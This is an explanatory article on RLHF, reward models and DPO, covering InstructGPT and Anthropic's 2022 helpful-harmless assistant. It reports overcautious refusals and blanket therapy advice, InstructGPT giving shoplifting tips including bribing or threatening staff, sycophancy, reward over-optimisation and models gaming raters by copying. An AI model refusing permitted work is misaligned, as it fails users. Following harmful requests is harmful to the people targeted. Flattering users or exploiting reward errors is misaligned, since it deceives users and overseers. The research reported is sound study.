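# Reward models and human preference feedback in successive versions of chat assistants

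## How human preferences are used to train a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the method with much of ChatGPT's success in 2022 and lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron among the other models trained with it. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages, along with training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

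Developers usually repeat the process, collecting new judgments on the latest model's answers, retraining, and releasing again. A needless refusal or a dangerous instruction from one version can therefore become a rejected example in the training data for the next. How well this works depends on which answers people choose, how accurately the reward model predicts those choices, and how strongly the developer optimizes the chat model for the reward model's score.

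### Why continuing text is not enough

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After this training, the model can only continue a text plausibly. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base was asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact, but only Tülu 3 produced something a user would accept as an answer.

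The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. This teaches the question-and-answer format quickly, but how closely a model imitates examples is a poor measure of how good its answers are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as picking a different synonym from the human writer. The objective also rewards the model for reproducing bad examples in the data. In addition, people have to write the examples, and for many requests they can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can produce one. A method that learns from people's judgements of answers can make use of that.

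### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

Early researchers tried collecting these judgments as absolute scores, then moved to comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also had trouble getting consistent fine-grained scores from people, and their tests on artificial tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful for training as scores. Comparisons mainly help the people giving the judgments. When Christiano and colleagues replaced those people with a program that knew the true score, comparisons worked much better than scores for simulated robots, but neither had a consistent advantage in video games.

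Comparisons are still noisy. When the researchers on Ziegler's team picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, and with their paid raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues used two options and supervised raters much more closely, which raised agreement between raters and researchers to 77%, about the level at which the researchers agreed among themselves (73%). Agreement probably can't go much higher on this kind of task, because some pairs have no clear winner.

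A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The label only means that the chosen answer is better than the other, as Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, and both may be wrong.

The method comes from these three papers. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, and already retrained the reward model while the language model was learning. Stiennon and colleagues then made it work well on summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned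 by imitation. Some of that advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five points. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach to instructions in general.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the chat model seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

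1. The developer gathers prompts, ideally ones that resemble what users will ask.
2. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt. Generation involves chance, so the answers differ. Developers may mix in answers from older versions or from people.
3. Raters say which answer is better, which yields preference pairs.
4. The developer trains the reward model on the pairs. The reward model is normally a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together.
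5. The developer trains the policy to produce answers with higher scores.
6. People and automated tests compare the new policy with the old one on prompts outside the training set.
7. If the results are good enough, the developer releases the new policy, and collection starts again with its answers.

The process is repeated because training changes the policy's answers, and a reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble its training data. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the game Pong using only comparisons made at the start of training, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and rallies went on almost endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Raters preferred the resulting summaries about two thirds of the time to those produced with a reward model trained only on the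 starting model's output. Fresh data made no difference for the easier task of continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style.

Continuous retraining was very difficult to run, however. A bug in any one part broke the whole process, and by the time Ziegler's team identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels had already been used to train the reward model. They concluded that it would be better to work in batches: collect a set of comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect the next set. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this method, and companies have continued to use it. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers comparisons weekly for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

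### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, but training needs a number for each answer. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, with a gap in Elo points corresponding to a probability of winning.

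Training makes these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example, if the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, to which the model had given a probability of only 27%, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. Over many thousands of pairs, the gaps between the reward model's scores come to match how often people choose one sort of answer over another.

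Only the gap between two answers' scores matters. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. (Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.) The gap reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If nine raters in ten find one reply slightly more pleasant than another, the best-fitting gap is about 2.2. The gap is only about 0.4 if six in ten notice that one reply avoids a dangerous mistake and the other four miss it, although this difference between the replies matters far more.

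### From scores to a new policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply train the policy to get the highest score possible. This goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' judgment and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards answers that it overrates. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

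maximise: expected reward − λ × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The weight λ (many papers write β) sets how heavily change is penalized.

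Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model had been trained. In Ziegler's storytelling tasks, the raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact ideal solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

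ideal π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is short. Substituting this expression into the objective turns it into λ log Z minus λ times the divergence between π and the ideal policy. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical.

The ideal policy is the starting policy with its probabilities reweighted, and the weight grows exponentially with the score. A rare answer can become common if it scores well and λ is small, but an answer that the starting policy would never give stays impossible. For example, if the starting policy gives the better of the two earlier answers (score 1.2) 1% of the time and the worse one (score 0.2) 99% of the time, the better answer's probability rises to 1.1% with λ = 10, 2.7% with λ = 1, and 99.6% with λ = 0.1.

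So a large λ keeps most of the old model's habits, good and bad, while a small λ lets the reward model's scores dominate the update. If λ is too small, it can cause over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The right value depends on the spread of the scores, so no single λ works in general. In practice, training also falls short of the ideal policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal policy's score and found that their own policy scored well below it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

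### Using the reward model

Reinforcement learning gave RLHF its name. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional model to predict the reward, reinforces answers that score higher than predicted, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, replaces the additional model's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

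Rejection sampling is simpler. The policy generates many answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 according to Lambert, the reward model selects the best, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on those answers as if people had written them. A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and show the user the best answer. Lambert reserves the name best-of-N sampling for that case, though others use it interchangeably with rejection sampling. This improves the answer without changing the model, but it requires generating many answers for each one shown.

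Developers can also use a reward model to compare candidate versions of a chat model. They run the candidates on the same prompts and compare their average scores, which is much faster than paying people to read every response. These scores are weak evidence if the candidates were trained against the same reward model, because a version that has learned to exploit its errors will score highest. New human comparisons are better evidence, but Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that trained it. A good result shows that the model satisfies those raters, but they may have been judging the wrong thing.

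Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the ideal solution above and solves it for the reward, which comes out as λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels, and what remains is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

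Every term on the right-hand side is a probability computed directly from the policy or its frozen starting copy. The developer can therefore train the policy itself on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, without sampling answers during training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute than reinforcement learning and is far easier to get working, and Meta used it for Llama 3. However, the model being trained learns from a fixed set of answers, which other models may have written, and gets no feedback on the answers it would now produce itself. The loss also only widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the probability of both can fall, and it is unclear where the lost probability goes. Lambert reads the published comparisons as putting DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, and adds that the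 choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Whose preferences

Most published work relies on paid raters hired through data companies or freelance platforms. This is the most controllable kind of feedback because developers can choose the prompts, write detailed instructions and check the work. It is also expensive. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars. A comparison by an AI grader, a language model that judges answers in place of a person, costs less than a cent.

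Raters may not reward what the developer intends, even when the developer writes their instructions. Ziegler's team told their raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, and the researchers called such models "smart copiers". Raters preferred the copies to the human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts, probably in part because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. The training had worked as designed, and the instructions were at fault. For the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters at length, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked their agreement with the researchers throughout.

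Some rater biases are harder to correct with instructions. Raters tend to favour longer answers, tidy formatting, a strong opening and agreement with their own opinions, and Lambert notes that these biases pass easily into the finished model. The preference for agreement is a source of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

Experts compare answers when an ordinary rater cannot tell which is right, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code. Their labels are more useful here because a confident wrong answer can easily persuade someone unable to check it. Experts are also scarce, and buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Experts can also guide other raters' work. In the summary experiments, the researchers' own judgments were the standard for the paid raters, so a small amount of careful labelling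 shaped a much larger amount of routine work.

Users give several kinds of feedback, which is abundant and costs little to collect. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, which produces an ordinary preference pair. A thumbs up or thumbs down rates only one answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply directly, and a developer has to train a model to predict the rating or use an algorithm made for unpaired labels. Behaviour, such as whether someone asks the same question again, closes the tab or stays on the page, is a more indirect signal. Developers may use any of this feedback to train the next model or only to compare existing ones, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Users know what they wanted better than any rater does, but they seldom check facts, only some of them rate answers, and those who stay longer have not necessarily had better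 help.

### What counts as a version

Here, a new version means a retrained model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) have changed. Product names do not reliably identify versions, because a company can retrain a model and keep the name, or put a new name on a product that uses the same model. A single project may also produce many versions that are never released to the public, each of which generates the answers for the next round of comparisons.

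Developers can improve a chat model without retraining it from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI released its small model OLMoE Instruct in autumn 2024, then released a second version that changed little except the post-training, the stages that come after the base model has learned from raw text. Lambert reports that the average score on a set of common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, a large gain. Post-training combines supervised fine-tuning, preference training and often reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, so the two averages don't show how much each contributed to the 13-point increase.

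## OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022

InstructGPT was a group of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3, its 2020 base model, to follow instructions. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which other developers use its models. The announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presents this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example of how InstructGPT differed from GPT-3. If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

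In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI took the stages that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries (supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, then PPO with a KL penalty) and applied them to almost anything a customer might ask. Developers of later assistants added other methods, such as DPO and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) discusses both alongside RLHF.

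### Raters and data

About 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI wrote example answers, ranked the models' answers and did the main evaluations. Ouyang's team chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and had to agree with the researchers roughly 75% of the time. Their replies to delicate prompts had to score about six out of seven on average. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

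The team needed instructions to train on, but customers seldom sent any to the original GPT-3. The contractors therefore wrote the first prompts, and OpenAI trained an early model on example answers to those prompts. Customers who tried that model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, supplied most of the later prompts. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed.

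The supervised fine-tuning dataset had 12,725 prompts with written answers, and contractors wrote nearly nine tenths of the prompts. The reward model's dataset had 33,207 prompts, four fifths of them from customers, each with several ranked answers. A third set of 31,144 customer prompts had no human labels and served only as inputs to the policy during reinforcement learning. Over 96% of the data was in English. The most common kind of request, at 46%, was to generate text such as a story or an advertisement.

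### From ranked lists to a reward model

Raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt instead of comparing two at a time. The team then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, leaving out ties. A ranking of K answers yields up to K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

The pairs of answers to one prompt overlap heavily, since each of nine answers appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely and predicted new ones worse. The team therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. This also took less computation, because the model processed each answer only once. The team used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.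 A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted choices better, but its training was unstable.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not explain the agreement. The team also divided the contractors into five groups, trained the reward model on the choices of four, and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data.

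Those figures look low partly because no model can predict every choice when people disagree. If two raters agree 73% of the time, a model that always picked the more popular answer would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement is on pairs where raters are evenly split, and the higher one if disagreement is equally likely on every pair. The reward model may therefore have been close to the limit, or as much as 14 points short of it.

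### What RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Raters who had not been screened and had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

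Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of this gain. Raters preferred the RLHF models most, followed by the model with supervised fine-tuning alone, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time, which is the paper's most direct measure of what RLHF added.

The 73.4% reflects additional human data as well as a different training method, because InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as the example answers. The two models also had different supervised stages. The team trained the baseline on the example answers for 16 passes and picked the version with the best reward-model score. The RLHF models started from a version trained for only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. This difference probably matters little, as the team tried several starting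 points and the results barely changed.

The additional training was cheap. The largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

### Truthfulness, invented facts and toxicity

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Human evaluators judged InstructGPT's answers truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On an automatic scorer, the 175-billion-parameter models scored 25% for GPT-3, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 69% for InstructGPT. According to the paper's acknowledgements, two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that this scorer exaggerated the gains. Even so, most of the improvement appears to have come from RLHF.

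In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, the team found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* also includes the supervised model, which had the lowest rate at 8%, compared with 17% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers produced with RLHF overall, but those answers contained invented information about twice as often as the supervised model's.

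For toxicity, the team had the models continue 5,000 passages, many of them already offensive, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The average scores of the 175-billion-parameter models depended on the instruction that came with the passage:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
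| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for disrespectful text. Both results would be expected from a model that follows instructions better. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone achieved nearly all of the reduction in toxicity, but raters liked its continuations least, and the team suspected they were very short or degenerate. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

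### The alignment tax

RLHF made the models worse at some standard language tasks. The team called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as intended. It worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use more capable but less well-behaved models. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

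| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the remedy, which was to keep training on GPT-3's original text during reinforcement learning. This adds a third term to the usual objective:

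maximise: expected reward − λ × KL(π, π₀) + γ × average log π(x), where x is a piece of pretraining text.

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The team set λ to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. Raters liked the resulting models, named InstructGPT, about as much as models trained without the pretraining examples.

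Raising the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler fix, did not restore the lost scores in tests on the smallest model. Even a penalty 100 times the usual size fell short, and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, which rarely require the skills that the benchmarks test.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF training did not fully reverse the drop in benchmark scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8, and InstructGPT scored 15.2, so most of that drop can't be due to RLHF.

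The size of the alignment tax still depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points across benchmarks from trying to instil good behaviour during pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of the training mix with alignment data and found no loss on any ability they tested.

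### The models that customers used

The models on the API differed slightly from those in the paper. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its announcement that they had learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different training method". Many outsiders missed this. In the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a researcher apologised for spending months attributing the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002, one of the API models, to RLHF.

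OpenAI later named the method FeedME. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 learned by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This resembles rejection sampling, with people selecting the answers. The first default InstructGPT models learned from human ratings, but not by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The win rates in the InstructGPT paper are for the research versions of these models.

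OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. Unlike text-davinci-002, it was trained with a reward model and PPO. Scale AI, which had supplied human feedback for the new model, reported in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that it was much better than its predecessor at classifying restaurant and shop reviews without examples and at writing rhymes, but that its summaries were wordy. When asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Raters' preference for longer answers could explain this, though the two models may have differed in more than the training method.

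### Whose preferences, and what happened to harmful requests

InstructGPT reflected the choices of its contractors, the researchers' instructions to them, and the prompts of OpenAI's customers, most of whom had come through a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. Ouyang's team did not present the model as aligned with human values in general. To save money, they usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed.

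The rating instructions may also have caused some of the model's faults. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors that might matter. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. They suspected, but did not test, that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

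During training, raters prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the team reversed that order because it cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness.

The team thought that perhaps the InstructGPT models' greatest limitation was that they readily followed harmful instructions. It picked a prompt to illustrate this, which asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 only produced more questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car, while InstructGPT gave advice, including switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee.

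OpenAI left training InstructGPT to refuse requests for later work, partly because the same output can be harmful in one application and useful in another. Toxic text, for example, can be used to train a filter. OpenAI also warned that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness the same year, and OpenAI added safety rewards when it trained GPT-4.

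## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: retraining every week on new comparisons

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, worked on harmful requests from the start. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat assistant trained on two sets of preference pairs, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For about five weeks, the team also retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly, using comparisons of answers from the latest policies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai's team with the first use of iterated RLHF, though Ziegler's team had already retrained a reward model during a training run.

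Anthropic used a simpler recipe than OpenAI, with no human-written example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Instead, the team recorded a base model's predictions with a set of example conversations in its prompt, then trained a copy to make the same predictions without them, a technique called context distillation. The team then trained a reward model (called a "preference model" in the paper) and used it to train the assistant with PPO. The KL penalty had a coefficient of λ = 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100, the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the score, and the team suspected it was unnecessary.

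The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language benchmarks, as it had InstructGPT's. Except on TriviaQA, a trivia test, the two largest models did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about equally well when it did. RLHF on a large model therefore doesn't have to cause the alignment tax that OpenAI measured at 175 billion parameters, although the two companies used mostly different benchmarks and their training differed in many ways.

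### Two tasks with opposite instructions

In both tasks a rater chatted with the assistant, saw two answers at each turn, and picked one. The conversation then continued from that answer.

For the helpfulness data, raters asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they did red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or trying to draw out toxic language. Here they picked the *more harmful* answer, and the team reversed these choices for training so that the reward model gave the less harmful answer the higher score.

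Anthropic let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Unlike OpenAI, it selected raters by spot-checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. The team hoped that a large, diverse dataset would make up for looser checking of the labels. Raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and Stiennon and colleagues had reached 77%.

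The comparisons fall into three sets, according to which models wrote the answers:

| Set | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Same kind of model, with a reward model selecting from usually 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | None |

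Nearly all the harmlessness data came from the model that Anthropic had at the beginning, and the weekly updates added none.

### Why raters picked the more harmful answer

The team also used the red-teaming data to find out how the models could fail. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that showing two answers gave the rater two chances per turn to catch the model misbehaving, and that each choice also produced a labelled pair for the reward model. Raters continued the conversation from the worse answer, which let them push a model as far as it would go. When the team tried asking for the less harmful answer instead, some raters made labelling errors because trying to provoke harm and avoid it at the same time confused them.

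When there are only two answers, picking the worse one gives the same information as picking the better one, but the choice also affects the rest of the conversation. A helpfulness conversation improves as it goes on because each turn builds on the better answer, while a red-teaming conversation gets worse. By the second or third turn of red-teaming, both answers continue an exchange in which the assistant has already gone along with something bad. The reward model's training data therefore included many degrees of bad behaviour and very few good ways to handle a harmful request.

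The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflicted. A reward model trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which answer raters found more helpful, and one trained only on helpfulness data did equally badly on harmlessness. This is because evasive answers tend to rank higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. Training on a mixture solved much of this problem, especially for large models, which may be better at distinguishing the two kinds of request. When the team gave errors on harmlessness pairs ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest.

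### Advice to seek therapy

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. This made the policies much less useful.

Bai and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training. To get a very good harmlessness score, a model probably only has to recognise harmful requests and give a reply like "I can't answer that". Helpfulness takes much more skill, so it improves more slowly. The team compared the policy's scores with those of the answers in the comparison data. On red-teaming prompts, the policy was already at the upper end of the range, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. It was well inside the range on helpfulness prompts. The team concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve.

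This explains why evasive answers won in general, but the team did not trace the therapy advice to particular pairs. The rating instructions may have contributed, because Anthropic's detailed guide to the *helpfulness* task told raters that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be humbler and encourage users to seek expert advice. A reward model could easily learn to favour such advice on too many questions.

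The team addressed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. They describe the change as a partial solution and don't report false refusal rates from before and after it. It gave helpfulness more weight, but the harmlessness data still contained few good answers to harmful requests. During the final model's training, the policy got no better at assigning higher probability to the less harmful answer in held-out pairs. The team suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason.

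The final model still gave some evasive replies. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, it claimed not to understand the question. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain what was wrong with a harmful request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They planned to collect new data in which raters picked the best answer. For harmlessness, Anthropic's later method, Constitutional AI, instead used an AI grader and written principles.

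### What the harmlessness data contained

Anthropic released the comparisons, so outsiders could check what its reward models had learned from. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the 42,000 answers chosen as less harmful. They classed only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the topic was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. One person judged each conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they fit Anthropic's own account of what was missing.

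Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three small, older models on the released data, once with the helpfulness pairs alone and once with everything. They tested the results on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused: helpfulness data only | Harmless requests refused: all data | Harmful requests refused: helpfulness data only | Harmful requests refused: all data |
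|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 1.4% | 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 1.0% | 63% |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more requests, both harmful and harmless. The test identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it also counted some confused replies, which are common in the dataset. The rate of false refusals also depended on which group a question mentioned. On harmless questions about discrimination, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of those containing "African American" and 30% of those containing "young". Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was much larger and trained with a different method, so its rates may have been quite different.

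A count over the whole dataset can hide this problem. *SEAL* (2024) labelled the features of the released answers and found that refusals made up 4.8% of the chosen answers and 4.8% of the rejected ones. Raters would produce an even split like this if they marked refusals down in the helpfulness task and up in the harmlessness task, but the totals do not separate the two tasks.

### Why high scores are the least reliable

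On ordinary answers, the scores from Anthropic's reward models predicted raters' choices well. When the gap between two scores implied that raters would pick one answer 80% of the time, they picked it about 80% of the time, although the models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident.

The preference model was less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. Bai and colleagues explain that good answers differ in subtler ways, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards these high-scoring answers.

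To see how far a policy could be trained before its reward scores became misleading, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first reward model and used the second only to check the results. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the first gave the policy a higher average score than the second. From that point, part of the policy's gain in score came from quirks of the first model that the second did not share. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem.

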